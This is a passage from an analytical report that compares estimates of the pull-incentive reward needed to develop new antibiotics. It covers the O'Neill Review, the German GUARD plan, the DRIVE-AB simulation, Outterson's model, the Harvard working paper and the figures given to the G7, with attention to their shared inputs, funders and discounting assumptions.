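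Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the total may also be low because some of the 15 drugs would be old ones adapted cheaply to a new use. The 2016 report does allow rewards for drugs based on old compounds. The 2015 report also suggests that the 11 improved drugs might not need the new incentive in the same form, since sales might cover their development costs. If the four breakthroughs each received the full $1.9 billion, a $16 billion budget would leave about $760 million for each of the other 11. Ferraro and colleagues doubt that improved drugs would earn enough from sales, and the record of recent launches supports their doubt.

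That record also casts doubt on whether the $1 billion reward is large enough. If a drug costs $1.9 billion and the reward covers $1 billion, sales have to be worth the remaining $0.9 billion at launch. At an 11% discount rate, that means about $150 million a year for ten years, more than three times the $46 million average that Evans and colleagues cite for recent launches. Outterson later criticised the early estimates as too low.

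O'Neill's team also wanted to pay more for drugs that met a greater medical need. Ferraro and colleagues point out that this makes the reward less predictable if officials judge the need only when the drug arrives. A company deciding whether to begin preclinical work would then have to guess both what its drug will do and how a future committee will rate it.

### A billion dollars that the developer may have to repay

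The Boston Consulting Group made a similar proposal to the German health ministry in February 2017. Its plan, the Global Union for Antibiotics Research and Development (GUARD), aimed for one important new antibiotic a year. Each would earn a "Global Launch Reward" of $1 billion, with $600 million paid over the first three years on the market and $400 million in years four to eight. Payments would stop if the drug proved unsafe or failed to meet the standard set for it.

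The developer would keep its sales income but return 30% of its profits to the fund until it had repaid the reward. If a drug made $50 million a year in profit, its developer would return $15 million a year, or $150 million over ten years. Full repayment would require $3.3 billion in profits. The clause would therefore cost the developer of an ordinary antibiotic little, while letting the public recover its money if a drug sold unexpectedly well.

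Ferraro and colleagues raise two objections to the repayment clause. They expect repayments to be small, because antibiotics need rewards when they make little profit. They also expect companies to value a reward less if they may have to give it back. These problems can't both be serious for the same drug, because a company that expects to repay very little has little reason to value the reward less. The clause matters mainly to companies that hope for a large market, which need the reward least.

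The $1 billion was only part of the German plan. A research fund would spend $200 million a year, including $87.5 million on preclinical projects. A development fund would lend companies up to 75% of the cost of phase 1 and 2 trials and up to half the cost of phase 3. It would forgive loans for drugs that failed and recover part of the money from the revenue of successful drugs.

These grants and loans would help less than one might expect from the percentages. On the Review's inputs, trials make up only about a quarter of a drug's capitalised cost, so the loans would reduce that cost by at most $270 million, even if no company repaid anything. One approval a year would require more than $500 million of preclinical spending a year. The research fund would cover about a sixth of that, reducing the capitalised cost by about another $190 million. The developer would still face a cost of about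 $1.1 billion at launch, excluding manufacturing and post-approval studies. If the $1 billion reward were paid in equal yearly instalments within each period, it would be worth about $700 million on the day of approval at an 11% discount rate, and sales would have to cover the rest of the developer's cost.

The plan excluded drugs that had already reached phase 2 when the scheme began. This would keep the fund from paying for some antibiotics that would have been developed anyway, but it would delay the first rewards by years.

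It is unclear how the consultants arrived at $1 billion. Ferraro and colleagues found that the consultants cited the 2015 O'Neill report, whose spreadsheet put the cost at $1.9 billion. The consultants also used the Review's success rates and trial costs, but gave no total cost of their own. They estimated that a company would want about $300 million on top of its ordinary cost of capital, because it could earn better returns on other kinds of medicine.

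### Two billion dollars as a planning figure

In a 2017 Office of Health Economics briefing, Ferraro and colleagues recommended using $2 billion per drug for planning. They started from Towse and colleagues' figure of $1.58 billion, in 2011 dollars, and raised it by 5% a year for five years to allow for rising research costs. This increase accounts for more than a fifth of the $2 billion.

The $2 billion is the full cost of developing a drug. To set a government reward, Ferraro and colleagues would subtract any grants the project had received and the income the company could expect from sales. They also expected the reward to depend on whether the drug began a new class. If the public paid the whole cost, 15 drugs would come to $30 billion over a decade, nearly twice O'Neill's $16 billion.

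Towse and colleagues considered their figure sensible partly because it was close to the Review's $1.9 billion, but the two figures cover different things. The Review's figure includes roughly $350 million for post-approval studies, marketing, manufacturing and regulatory work, while theirs leaves out post-approval studies. For research and trials alone, the Review's inputs give $1.55 billion, which is close to Towse and colleagues' figure before the 5% annual increases but well below it afterwards.

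The US Presidential Advisory Council on Combating Antibiotic-Resistant Bacteria gave a range of $1–2 billion per drug. That range includes both the German reward and the British cost estimate, so it does little to settle which is closer to the truth.

### How many independent estimates there were

Several people worked on more than one of these estimates. Outterson (2014) told Congress that he had been a consultant to Eastern Research Group and a co-author of its report, and he later co-wrote the proposal for a base payment of $200 million a year for five years. Jorge Mestre-Ferrandiz, a co-author of the 2017 briefing, had helped O'Neill's team estimate development costs. Adrian Towse co-wrote that briefing, the 2010 estimate by Sharma and Towse, and the analysis that supplied the $1.58 billion. Ferraro and colleagues therefore checked their figure against the Review's, which a member of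 their own team had helped to produce.

Pfizer paid for the 2017 briefing and could comment on a draft, though the Office of Health Economics kept editorial control. A drug company benefits from a high estimate, so the funding is a reason for caution. But the government-funded Review's inputs produce about the same starting figure as the briefing's.

The estimates also shared data. O'Neill's team used the same 33% success rate for phase 1 as Sertkaya and colleagues, and the two teams' durations for all five stages of development match to within half a month. Sertkaya and colleagues published a year earlier, so O'Neill's team probably took these numbers from them, directly or through another source. The Boston Consulting Group then took its success rates and trial costs from the Review.

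That leaves about two partly independent estimates of cost. The first comes from Sertkaya and colleagues, whose work O'Neill's team drew on, as the German plan then drew on O'Neill's. The second comes from Towse and colleagues, who used their own trial costs and higher success rates. The similar totals are some evidence that developing an antibiotic costs more than $1.5 billion once failures and investors' returns are included. There is much less evidence for a $1 billion reward. O'Neill's team reached that figure by leaving out most of the return on capital, and the German consultants appear to have copied it.

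## DRIVE-AB's simulation of how many antibiotics a reward would bring

The early estimates concern what one typical antibiotic would need, but a government planning a budget also needs to know how many antibiotics a reward would bring and how many of those would have come anyway. DRIVE-AB, a European consortium that ran from 2014 to 2017, built a computer simulation to estimate both. In its final report, Årdal and colleagues recommend a reward of $1 billion, on top of sales, for each innovative antibiotic. By "innovative" they mean a drug that existing resistance does not already weaken, most likely because it has a new chemical structure or attacks a new target in the bacterium. They estimate that the reward would raise the number of new classes reaching the market over 30 years from about four to about 18.

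### How the simulation works

The simulation follows individual projects month by month for 30 years. Each new project starts at the preclinical stage in a small company with no money. Between 0.5 and 3 innovative projects enter per month, and the published results correspond to an average of about 630 over the 30 years. Projects for drugs from known classes that would still improve treatment enter more often, at 3 to 8 per month. The simulation also includes real antibiotics that were already in trials when it began.

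The program draws each project's costs, durations, chances of success and sales at random from triangular distributions, which are defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value.

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical success | 17.5% | 35.2% | 69% |
| Phase 1 success | 25% | 33% | 83.7% |
| Phase 2 success | 34% | 50% | 74% |
| Phase 3 success | 31.4% | 67% | 78.6% |
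| Approval | 83% | 85% | 99% |
| Preclinical cost | $14m | $21m | $29m |
| Phase 3 cost | $28m | $63m | $168m |
| Net sales in first year | $0 | $22m | $67m |
| Net sales in tenth year | $0 | $490m | $800m |

Most of these numbers come from Sertkaya and colleagues' 2014 study for the US health department. That study covered American sales, so the DRIVE-AB team doubled the market size to make it global. They also halved each drug's market share, because a company takes longer to win customers worldwide, and the two changes cancel out. *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises*, a newer survey that also fed into the simulation, found that small companies expected to do early development more cheaply than large companies had reported.

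A project first takes any grant it is eligible for. If it gets none, the simulation picks another source of money at random: a venture capital fund, a partnership with a large company, or a sale to one. Venture capital pays for the next phase only. Large companies are an option only after preclinical work, and they pay for everything up to approval. If a project gets no money, there is a wait before the next attempt, and the wait grows longer each time.

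Before each phase, whoever is paying for the project calculates its ENPV, including any reward. They drop the project if the result is below their minimum, which is zero for venture investors and between $50 million and $500 million for large companies. If they continue, the simulation randomly determines whether the drug passes the phase.

The program then divides the number of approvals by the number of projects that entered. Without a reward or grants, 0.78% of projects succeed in the main scenario, which gives 4.9 innovative antibiotics from 630 projects.

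### The cost of each additional antibiotic

The simplest estimate of the cost per additional antibiotic uses the consortium's headline figures. Eighteen rewards of $1 billion cost $18 billion, and four of the 18 antibiotics would have come without them. The public therefore pays about $1.3 billion for each of the 14 additional antibiotics.

This slightly understates the cost, because the two headline figures come from different sets of runs. The figure of 18 matches runs in which developers also received grants. Without grants, a $1 billion reward brings 16.5 antibiotics, 11.6 more than with no reward, at a cost of $1.4 billion per additional antibiotic. With grants, adding the reward raises the number from 5.7 to 18.4, also at about $1.4 billion per additional antibiotic, excluding the grants. Grants that cover 20% of costs up to phase 2 come to about $8.6 million per project, or $5.4 billion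 for 630 projects.

The table shows the same calculation for other reward sizes, using the runs without grants. The totals are nominal, so they don't account for the many years before governments would pay most of the money.

| Reward, on top of sales | Innovative antibiotics in 30 years | Total rewards | Cost per additional antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | – | – |
| $400 million | 6.0 | $2.4bn | $2.2bn |
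| $600 million | 11.1 | $6.7bn | $1.1bn |
| $800 million | 16.3 | $13.0bn | $1.1bn |
| $1 billion | 16.5 | $16.5bn | $1.4bn |
| $1.25 billion | 18.8 | $23.5bn | $1.7bn |
| $1.5 billion | 19.4 | $29.1bn | $2.0bn |
| $2 billion | 20.3 | $40.6bn | $2.6bn |

A $400 million reward is a poor bargain even though each payment is small, because it brings only about one extra antibiotic and most of the money goes to the five that would have been developed anyway. Rewards above $1.5 billion achieve little more because, at that level, almost every project that can succeed scientifically is already profitable.

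A government could also reward useful drugs from known classes. Rewards of $1 billion each would raise the number of these drugs from about 15 to 52 and cost an additional $52 billion. Årdal and colleagues suggest smaller rewards for such drugs and a limit on their number. They don't want to exclude these drugs completely, because developers warned that they might leave the field if only new classes qualified.

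### Why the consortium chose $1 billion

Årdal and colleagues call a $1 billion reward the most efficient choice because the last few antibiotics are so expensive. Raising the reward to $1.5 billion adds $12.6 billion to the total cost and yields about three more drugs, at more than $4 billion each. They suggest that these last drugs are the most scientifically ambitious or have the fewest patients. The simulation can't show that the drugs are more ambitious, because it gives innovative projects the same odds and costs as all the others. The last drugs to arrive are those for which the program drew high costs, low sales or demanding investors.

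The same argument supports a reward of $800 million over one of $1 billion. In the runs without grants, the extra $200 million per drug raises the total by $3.5 billion but adds only 0.2 antibiotics. The appendix to the consortium's report also identifies $800 million as the point of greatest improvement for a partially delinked reward. With grants, raising the reward from $800 million to $1 billion brings 1.8 more antibiotics, at about $2.8 billion each.

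Differences this small may be due to chance. With a $1 billion reward, 3.07% of projects succeeded when grants covered 20% of early costs, but only 2.79% succeeded when grants covered 40%. That gap is equivalent to almost two antibiotics over 30 years, even though more grant money shouldn't lead to fewer drugs. Aiming above $800 million would also leave a margin for error. The number of antibiotics falls to 11 at $600 million, so a government that chose $800 million but had underestimated costs could get a third fewer antibiotics than it expected.

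The consortium also noted that its figure was close to the O'Neill Review's and the Boston Consulting Group's, but those estimates relied on much of the same data.

The consortium preferred five yearly instalments of $200 million because a single payment would fall in one budget year and leave the funder with little control afterwards. With instalments, the funder can stop paying if regulators withdraw the drug or the company breaks its promises on supply and careful use. The simulation also spreads the reward over five years, so the $1 billion already allows for the delay in payment.

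A fully delinked reward of $1.25 billion would bring roughly the same number of antibiotics. Only $250 million more is needed to make up for the loss of all sales income because, in the simulation, sales grow slowly and peak in the tenth year, and the venture investors discount them at 18% or more. Income that arrives so late hardly affects their decision to start.

### The assumptions that matter most

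Årdal and colleagues tested how much each input changed the share of projects that reached approval. The chance of scientific success had the largest effect, with the share ranging from zero to 8.9% as it varied. Varying expected sales produced a range of zero to 3.5%. Research costs, investors' discount rates and large companies' minimum ENPV each changed the share by about one percentage point or less.

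If twice as many innovative projects began, the simulation would produce twice as many antibiotics both with and without a reward. The total cost would double, but the cost per additional antibiotic would stay the same. This per-antibiotic cost is therefore more reliable than the headline estimate of 18 new classes, which depends on an entry rate that the team had to invent.

The main results also cover only a narrow part of the simulation, the cases in which venture investors require 18% to 30% a year, large companies want an ENPV of at least $200 million, and the drug earns no more than $1.5 billion over its patent life. Årdal and colleagues considered these conditions realistic and chose them partly because they make the effect of incentives "meaningful". Only about a fifth of the markets the program could draw are small enough to qualify.

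A reward would add fewer antibiotics if markets were larger. In a wider set of runs, 2.3% of projects with expected sales of about $1.5 billion succeeded without any reward. At that rate, about 14 innovative antibiotics would arrive without a reward, and even a very large one could add only six or seven. Later evidence supports the consortium's choice of small markets, since Evans and colleagues cite average sales of $46 million a year for recent launches, which is less than $500 million over ten years.

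The ENPV formula printed in the appendix may have a more serious problem. It adds up a project's discounted income and costs, then multiplies the total by the chance that the drug reaches the end of its patent life. The standard calculation counts preclinical costs in full, but the printed formula multiplies them by the same small probability as the income.

In an example that leaves out sales for simplicity, a venture investor requires an 18% annual return on a project with the simulation's most likely inputs, which give it a 3.3% chance of approval. If success were certain, then discounted to the start of preclinical work, a $1 billion reward would be worth about $140 million and development costs would total about $64 million. The printed formula multiplies the $76 million difference by 3.3%, giving an ENPV of $2.5 million, so the investor goes ahead. In the standard calculation, the reward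 is worth only $4.6 million and expected costs are about $19 million, so the investor would refuse unless the reward were about $4 billion.

The formula may be a misprint, and the program may do the calculation correctly, but the results are easier to explain if the program uses the formula as printed. With the standard calculation, most venture investors in the main scenario would turn down a preclinical project even with a $1 billion reward. Yet in the simulation, that reward brings nearly four-fifths of the antibiotics that any reward can bring. If the program does use the printed formula, the consortium's figure is much too low for companies that depend on venture capital.

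The printed formula would also make grants look less useful, because it shrinks the early costs that grants cover. In the simulation, grants alone raise the share of successful projects only from 0.76% to 0.94%. Okhravi, Callegari and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating market entry rewards for antibiotics development*, likewise conclude that improving revenues may be more efficient than reducing costs. They belong to the team that built the simulation, so their paper is not an independent check. The simulation leaves out grants for basic research, which could increase the number of projects that enter.

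Another limitation is that the count stops at approval. *Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe* points out that a company may go bankrupt even after receiving a reward, if the reward is too small or the company manages it badly. Some of the 18 antibiotics might therefore not stay on the market.

### Disagreements inside the consortium

The members did not agree on every recommendation. Some of the people the consortium consulted wanted a reward above $1 billion, while others thought $1 billion was excessive. Årdal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a precise figure. Outside the consortium, a *Food and Drug Law Journal* article by Darrow and Powers cites a 2022 report by the US National Academies for the view that a reward of $500 million to $2 billion may be too much.

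The members also disagreed about advertising. The main proposal would let a company promote its antibiotic if it sent the material to a regulator at least 90 days beforehand. Some members would instead ban promotion by companies, with a few exceptions for information about how to use the drug.

Some members feared that partial delinkage would encourage overselling, but supporters had some practical evidence for it. Norwegian officials who worked with DRIVE-AB on a national scheme saw little value in full delinkage because Norwegian doctors already use antibiotics sparingly. They thought a payment on top of sales would be simpler to run. Some small companies also said that full delinkage would look like a cap on revenue and put off investors. *Antibiotics—From There to Where?* adds that partial delinkage leaves room for generic manufacturers to enter the market when the developer's exclusive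 rights end.

Other members wanted a new international body to own the patents on every rewarded antibiotic and arrange its manufacture and sale. This would give the public tight control over last-resort drugs. Årdal and colleagues rejected the idea because the body would have to pay for work that developers otherwise do, and because governments were unlikely to give so much money to an organisation they did not control.

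### What industry membership may have changed

The seven companies in the consortium included GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Merck, and their in-kind contributions made up about a third of its €9.4 million budget. Companies like these could one day claim the reward. ReAct, a group that had represented civil society in the project through Uppsala University, withdrew in May 2017. The consortium says ReAct cited conflicts of interest and governance problems. Årdal and colleagues write that they regretted the loss and that all partners had been free to comment on drafts.

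The companies' influence is easiest to see in the choice of incentive. The consortium considered 35 incentives and kept only those that academic, industry and public policy members all rated as effective, so any of the three groups could block an idea. Under one proposal, a public body would hire developers through competitive tenders and own the resulting patents. Seven of the 14 people who rated it thought it would strongly stimulate innovation. All five who rated it as weak or useless came from industry, and the consortium dropped it.

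But the consortium also rejected something the companies might have wanted, a voucher that would let a company extend the monopoly on one of its best-selling drugs. It did so because the voucher would probably cost governments more than paying a reward directly.

There is less evidence that the companies raised the size of the reward. After talks with them, the team lowered the maximum yearly sales to $800 million. Lower sales normally mean that a drug needs a larger reward, but the headline results already exclude drugs with large markets, so this change probably had little effect. The minimum ENPV of $200 million to $500 million for large companies is more questionable, because a high minimum increases the reward a project needs and Årdal and colleagues give little evidence for their range.

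### What has happened since

A full test would require governments to offer the reward for at least one development cycle and then count the new projects companies started. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* describes the British subscription pilot as a test of paying for access instead of volume. Such a pilot can show whether delinkage works in practice, but not whether $1 billion would quadruple the number of new classes. Agreement with some other simulations would not be good evidence either, because they share inputs with DRIVE-AB's. *Economics of Public Antibiotics Development*, for example, also takes its inputs from Sertkaya and colleagues.

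Recent approvals allow a rough check of the simulation's forecast for a world with no reward. That forecast is about 46 approvals for antibiotics of all kinds in 30 years, or about 12 in eight years. The World Health Organization counts 17 approvals against priority bacteria since July 2017, so the forecast was in the right range but probably somewhat low.

Årdal and colleagues also listed seven innovative antibiotics that were in trials at the time, and expected about two of them to reach the market within five years. Regulators have since approved at least three. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lefamulin in 2019, while gepotidacin and zoliflodacin took longer than five years. None of the three had been promised a $1 billion reward. But Årdal and colleagues argued that some companies were continuing such projects because they expected governments to introduce new incentives.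 If so, some of the antibiotics that seem to have been developed without a reward were partly a response to the prospect of one, and fewer would arrive if companies stopped expecting it.

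## The larger estimates since 2021 and the figures prepared for the G7

DRIVE-AB and the German plan both settled on $1 billion per antibiotic. Estimates since 2021 range from $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion, and most come from one model by Kevin Outterson, a law professor at Boston University. Outterson also directs CARB-X, which uses money from governments and foundations to give grants for early antibiotic research. The figure later given to G7 ministers almost certainly came from his model too.

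### One model, five answers

The model starts at the hit-to-lead stage, in which chemists try to improve a compound that has shown some effect on bacteria. It ends 26 years later, when generic copies reach the market. Outterson entered a cost, a duration and a chance of success for each phase up to approval, then sales and further costs for the years after. The model calculates the payment that gives the developer an expected return of 10% a year, as Outterson told a US advisory council before publication (Outterson 2021, *Antibacterial R&D*).

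Anyone can download the spreadsheet and change its inputs. Boston University paid for the work, and Outterson says he made all the coding decisions himself, although Pfizer had given him its internal model. In *Written Testimony*, Outterson (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had used only publicly available data. He could have used Pfizer's model and still relied only on public data if he took the structure from Pfizer and the numbers from published studies. A drug company's structure could still favour a high estimate, for example by including costs that other models leave out, but readers can check the formulas for this.

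Healthcare Economist lists the results, with lower and upper bounds in brackets:

| How the developer earns its return | Company develops the drug from the start | Company buys the drug when it is ready for phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales alone | $1.9bn in the peak year ($1.6–3.8bn) | – |
| One payment at launch, plus sales | $2.2bn ($1.5–4.8bn) | $1.6bn ($0.9–2.6bn) |
| Ten-year subscription, no sales income | $4.2bn ($3.3–8.9bn) | $3.1bn ($2.2–4.8bn) |

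These figures are easy to confuse because $2.2 billion is both the best estimate for a payment at launch and the lower bound for one of the subscriptions, and $4.8 billion is the upper bound for two different arrangements.

Sales alone are not a realistic way to provide the reward needed. Only two antibiotics launched since 2000 have sold more than $1 billion in a year. Linezolid peaked at $1.35 billion and daptomycin at $1.31 billion.

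Most of the $2 billion gap between the $2.2 billion single payment and the $4.2 billion subscription comes from delay. The subscription pays $420 million a year for ten years. At a 10% discount rate, those payments are worth $2.6 billion on the day of approval if the first arrives a year later, or $2.8 billion if it arrives that day. This is $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion more than the single payment, and the difference replaces the income from sales after the costs of supply. The remaining $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion of the gap compensates for the delay.

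### Why some people cite $3.1 billion and others $4.2 billion

In his newsletter and slides, Outterson gives $3.1 billion as his best estimate for full delinkage. He assumes that a company or fund pays $500 million for a drug that has passed phase 1, then takes it through the remaining trials. He had in mind buyers like the AMR Action Fund, a $1 billion fund that drug companies set up to help bring two to four new antibiotics to market by 2030.

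OHE instead uses $4.2 billion, which covers the whole of development, because a reward should also attract projects at earlier stages. The Center for Global Development uses $4.5 billion to estimate what Britain would gain from an incentive programme. That is roughly what $4.2 billion would become after a year of inflation at 2022 rates.

The choice between the two figures depends on who pays for early research. The two subscriptions differ by $110 million a year, which is worth about $120 million at the start of phase 2 under the WHO model's success rates and times. A company that did all the early work itself would therefore have to sell its drug for about $620 million to earn a 10% return, but a buyer who expects a $3.1 billion subscription can afford to pay only $500 million.

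Grants can cover the shortfall. Companies that CARB-X supports pay only 10% to 20% of their projects' costs, so $500 million could reward them well. The $3.1 billion figure therefore makes sense for a government that expects grants for early research to continue, as Outterson recommends. He estimates that the pull incentive would have to rise by several billion dollars if the grants stopped. But he also found that companies would still need a pull incentive even if grants covered all preclinical costs, because trials and post-approval studies cost too much compared with what antibiotics earn.

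The assumed sale is also far from what happens now. The AMR Action Fund could buy only two drugs at $500 million each, with nothing left for trials. Evans and colleagues consider a sale at around $600 million unrealistic for an antibiotic company in today's market. Buyers would pay more if they expected a subscription, so the assumption could still hold, but investors in early research would have to trust the government to keep paying a subscription more than a decade later.

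The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade body whose members would benefit from a higher figure, paid for OHE's report. OHE's reason for choosing $4.2 billion is still sound for a government that wants the reward to prompt new projects without relying on grants.

### Whether the earlier figures were too low

Outterson gives four reasons why the earlier reports' reward estimates were too small. The reports overestimated sales, underestimated manufacturing and post-approval costs, assumed too much success in preclinical work, and left out what buyers would still pay for a partially delinked drug.

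His criticism of the sales forecasts is the best supported. OHE notes that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed a new antibiotic would sell as well as daptomycin, the most successful antibiotic of the past two decades. According to Outterson's slides, antibiotics launched in the 2010s had median US sales of $16.2 million in 2020. Evans and colleagues describe what appears to be the same median as global revenue, but this makes little difference because the United States accounts for 84% of global revenue from patented antibiotics, so the global median would be about $19 million.

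Errors in sales forecasts greatly affect a partially delinked reward. At a 10% discount rate, $100 million a year for ten years is worth $614 million at launch, so a forecast that is $100 million a year too high makes the reward about $600 million too small. DRIVE-AB's main results allowed for sales of up to $1.5 billion over a drug's patent life, or about $150 million a year if that life is ten years. Recent antibiotics have averaged about $100 million a year less. For a drug at the top of DRIVE-AB's range, this error could explain up to half of the gap between DRIVE-AB's estimate of $1 billion and Outterson's of $2.2 billion.

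Post-approval costs explain less of the difference. DRIVE-AB allowed only $10 million for them, as OHE points out, while Towse and colleagues allowed $40 million. OHE compares the $10 million with "out-of-pocket costs of $354 million" in Towse and colleagues' paper, but that figure equals the sum of their costs for every stage of one successful drug, including those before approval.

DRIVE-AB's figure of $10 million for post-approval costs looks too low, but correcting it would not raise the reward by much. Only drugs that succeed have these costs, so the reward does not have to cover them for failed projects. Using the O'Neill Review's $146 million instead would add at most $136 million to a reward paid at launch. Manufacturing costs could matter more, since a company may have to prepare for production before it knows whether its trials will succeed.

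CARB-X's record allows a rough check of the success rates assumed in these estimates. Outterson testified that CARB-X has supported 124 projects since 2016 and that 28 of them, or 23%, have reached human testing. The final share may be higher because some projects are still running. The total also includes vaccines and diagnostic tests. The rate so far is well below the 35% or more that Sertkaya and colleagues, DRIVE-AB and WHO assumed, but above the O'Neill Review's 17%.

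CARB-X's projects probably also do better than most. An independent evaluation found that their odds of entering clinical development were nearly five times those of similar projects without its support. Some of the unsupported projects may have stopped for lack of money, though, and a reward could help with that.

However, the earlier reports underestimated the success rate in trials. Outterson's slides cite a US Food and Drug Administration study in which 23% of antibiotics that entered human trials won approval. The corresponding rate is about 9% in Sertkaya and colleagues' model, 12% in the O'Neill Review, 17% in the WHO model and 19% in Towse and colleagues' paper. If 23% of projects succeed in preclinical work and 23% of those succeed in trials, there is one approval for about every 19 projects. Sertkaya and colleagues assumed 30 projects per approval, and the O'Neill Review assumed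 50. Updating both rates would therefore lower their cost estimates.

Starting the calculation at the hit-to-lead stage raises the cost, because companies do this work for many projects that fail, and they wait longest to recover what they spend on it.

Outterson's fourth reason is that the earlier estimates left out what the public pays for the antibiotic through sales. That is a good argument against treating a partially delinked reward as the cheaper choice. But the omission cannot have made the earlier rewards too small, because the developer receives the sales income whether or not economists count it as a public cost.

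### The Harvard working paper

Evans and colleagues' paper, published by the Harvard Kennedy School in May 2024, is the main newer attempt to calculate a reward. Its central estimate of the reward needed for an 11% return is $260 million a year for ten years, or $2.6 billion in total, with a range of $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion. The paper has not gone through formal review.

Evans and colleagues collected published costs for each phase, converted them to 2023 dollars and took the median, so that one unusually high or low study would not distort the result. They used only antibiotic data where they could, but for preclinical work they also drew on figures for medicines in general. They assumed that sales would peak at $50 million a year, two years after launch. That peak is close to what recent antibiotics have earned and far below most earlier forecasts.

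Their model also starts with a compound that has already shown some effect, so it excludes the search for one. The two models treat overheads, a company's general running costs, differently. Outterson argued that these should be added to published development costs, but Evans and colleagues left them out of their main calculation because they thought the published costs already mostly included them.

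Evans and colleagues write that their result is "very close" to Outterson's $3.1 billion, but that is the wrong figure to compare because it is for a fully delinked subscription for a drug that a company buys at phase 2. Evans and colleagues calculate a reward for a project that begins before human trials, and they count sales income separately. It is better to compare the rewards as single payments at launch. Outterson's figure is then $2.2 billion for a company that develops the drug from the start, and Evans and colleagues' ten payments are worth $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion.

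Towse and colleagues had proposed almost the same yearly payment in 2017, a global fee of $262 million a year for ten years, in addition to a price of $120 per day of treatment. But they wanted an expected net present value of $100 million at the start, while Evans and colleagues' payment lets investors just earn their required return. The two studies also made different assumptions about sales, so the match is probably a coincidence.

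The Boston Consulting Group also raised its estimate. In 2017, in work for the German government, it had proposed $1 billion. Evans and colleagues report that its 2022 estimate was a minimum of $2 billion to $3 billion for the first drug of a new class, paid over five to ten years. The firm did not publish its inputs, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from higher costs and how much from lower expected sales.

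Evans and colleagues estimate that six new antibiotics over ten years would cost about $16 billion. O'Neill's team had hoped to get 15 antibiotics for the same sum. The target of six comes from Outterson's paper. The Harvard paper is only a partly independent check on Outterson's results, because he commented on a draft and one of its three authors works at his university.

### What the G7 asked for and what it received

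Outterson's paper appeared in November 2021, and in December the G7 finance ministers promised to do more to fix the antibiotic market. In the G7 (2021) statement on antibiotic development, they asked for a "progress update" in 2022 from the World Health Organization and the Global AMR R&D Hub, an international body that tracks research funding. They did not ask for an estimate of how large a reward should be.

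*Incentives for R&D*, a page on the physician John Rex's website AMR.Solutions, describes the 2022 report as a response to a request for the "state of play". AMR.Solutions (2023) describes a second report, from 2023, as an update for ministers.

The third report, the Global AMR R&D Hub and WHO's *Incentivising the development of new antibacterial treatments* (2024), says that a pull incentive should be large and predictable enough to stimulate research, and puts the amount at about $220 million to $480 million a year per drug for ten years. The total, $2.2 billion to $4.8 billion, is the same as Outterson's range for a fully delinked subscription. The report attributes the range to "estimates from 2021", so the Hub and WHO adopted an existing estimate.

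The report gives this range as the amount needed per antimicrobial, but in Outterson's model it applies only when a company buys a drug at phase 2 for $500 million. If the company develops the drug from the start, the range is $330 million to $890 million a year. A minister who offered $220 million a year for such a drug, the lower end of the published range, would be offering little more than half of Outterson's best estimate of $420 million.

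The sums also dated from 2021. Adjusting them for the rise of about 16% in US consumer prices by 2024 would bring the range to roughly $255 million to $555 million a year.

The same report says that antibiotic research needs another $250 million to $400 million a year in push funding. This is a worldwide total for grants, whereas the similar range for the pull incentive is a yearly payment for each successful drug.

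### The estimates on a like basis

The table lists the main estimates. It leaves out the reports by OHE and for the G7, which reuse Outterson's results, and the Boston Consulting Group's 2022 estimate, whose inputs are unpublished. A dash marks an unclear detail.

| Estimate | Sum per drug | Delinkage | Starting stage | Discount rate | Price year | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, 2014 | $0.92bn in stages | Partial | Preclinical | 11% | 2012 | US health department |
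| O'Neill Review, 2016 | $0.8–1.3bn | Partial | Preclinical | 11% | – | British government |
| German plan, 2017 | $1bn over eight years | Partial, with some profits returned | Preclinical | 9% | – | German health ministry |
| Towse and colleagues, 2017 | $2.6bn over ten years | Partial | Preclinical | 11% | 2011 | – |
| Ferraro and colleagues, 2017 | $2bn, before subtracting sales and grants | Full cost of the drug | Preclinical | 11% | 2016 | Pfizer |
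| DRIVE-AB, 2018 | $1bn over five years | Partial | Preclinical | 18–30% for venture investors | – | European Union and drug companies |
| Outterson, 2021 | $4.2bn over ten years | Full | Hit-to-lead | 10% | 2021 | Boston University |
| Same | $2.2bn at launch | Partial | Hit-to-lead | 10% | 2021 | Same |
| Same | $3.1bn over ten years | Full | Phase 2, after a $500m purchase | 10% | 2021 | Same |
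| Same | $1.6bn at launch | Partial | Phase 2, after a $500m purchase | 10% | 2021 | Same |
| Evans and colleagues, 2024 | $2.6bn over ten years | Partial | Preclinical | 11% | 2023 | None named |

Sertkaya and colleagues' $0.92 billion is the total reward for one example, a skin-infection drug that reaches approval. The funder would pay $59 million when the drug completed preclinical work, $76 million after phase 1, $165 million after phase 2, $495 million after phase 3 and $124 million on approval. If the drug passed phase 2 and then failed, its developer would keep the first three payments. At the average success rates in their model, the scheme would therefore cost the funder about $1.9 billion for each drug approved, more than twice the $0.92 billion that most summaries quote.

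To compare the studies fairly, the next table expresses each estimate as a single payment at launch, in 2023 dollars, to a company that develops the drug itself and expects to sell $50 million of it a year. For the three older sets of inputs, it starts from the full cost of a drug at launch instead of the reward that the report proposed. It then adjusts for US consumer price inflation and subtracts about $0.3 billion for sales.

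| Source of the inputs | Payment at launch |
|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues | $1.9bn |
| O'Neill Review | $2.1bn |
| Towse and colleagues | $1.9bn |
| Outterson | $2.5bn |
| Evans and colleagues | $1.5–1.8bn |

These figures are approximate. Sertkaya and colleagues' figure leaves out manufacturing and post-approval costs. Outterson's figure uses his own sales forecast, and it would be somewhat higher at the 11% rate the others use. DRIVE-AB and the German plan have no separate rows because they took most of their inputs from Sertkaya and colleagues and from the O'Neill Review.

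The proposals in the first table range from $0.8 billion to $4.2 billion, a spread of $3.4 billion. Putting them on the same basis reduces the spread to about $1 billion. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from when the developer receives the money, whether it keeps its sales income and whether the reward covers investors' full return. The remaining $1 billion probably reflects Outterson's broader view of costs.

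The data behind the early proposals already implied a reward of about $2 billion for a drug with modest sales. Later researchers could therefore double the reward without finding that antibiotics had become much more expensive to develop.

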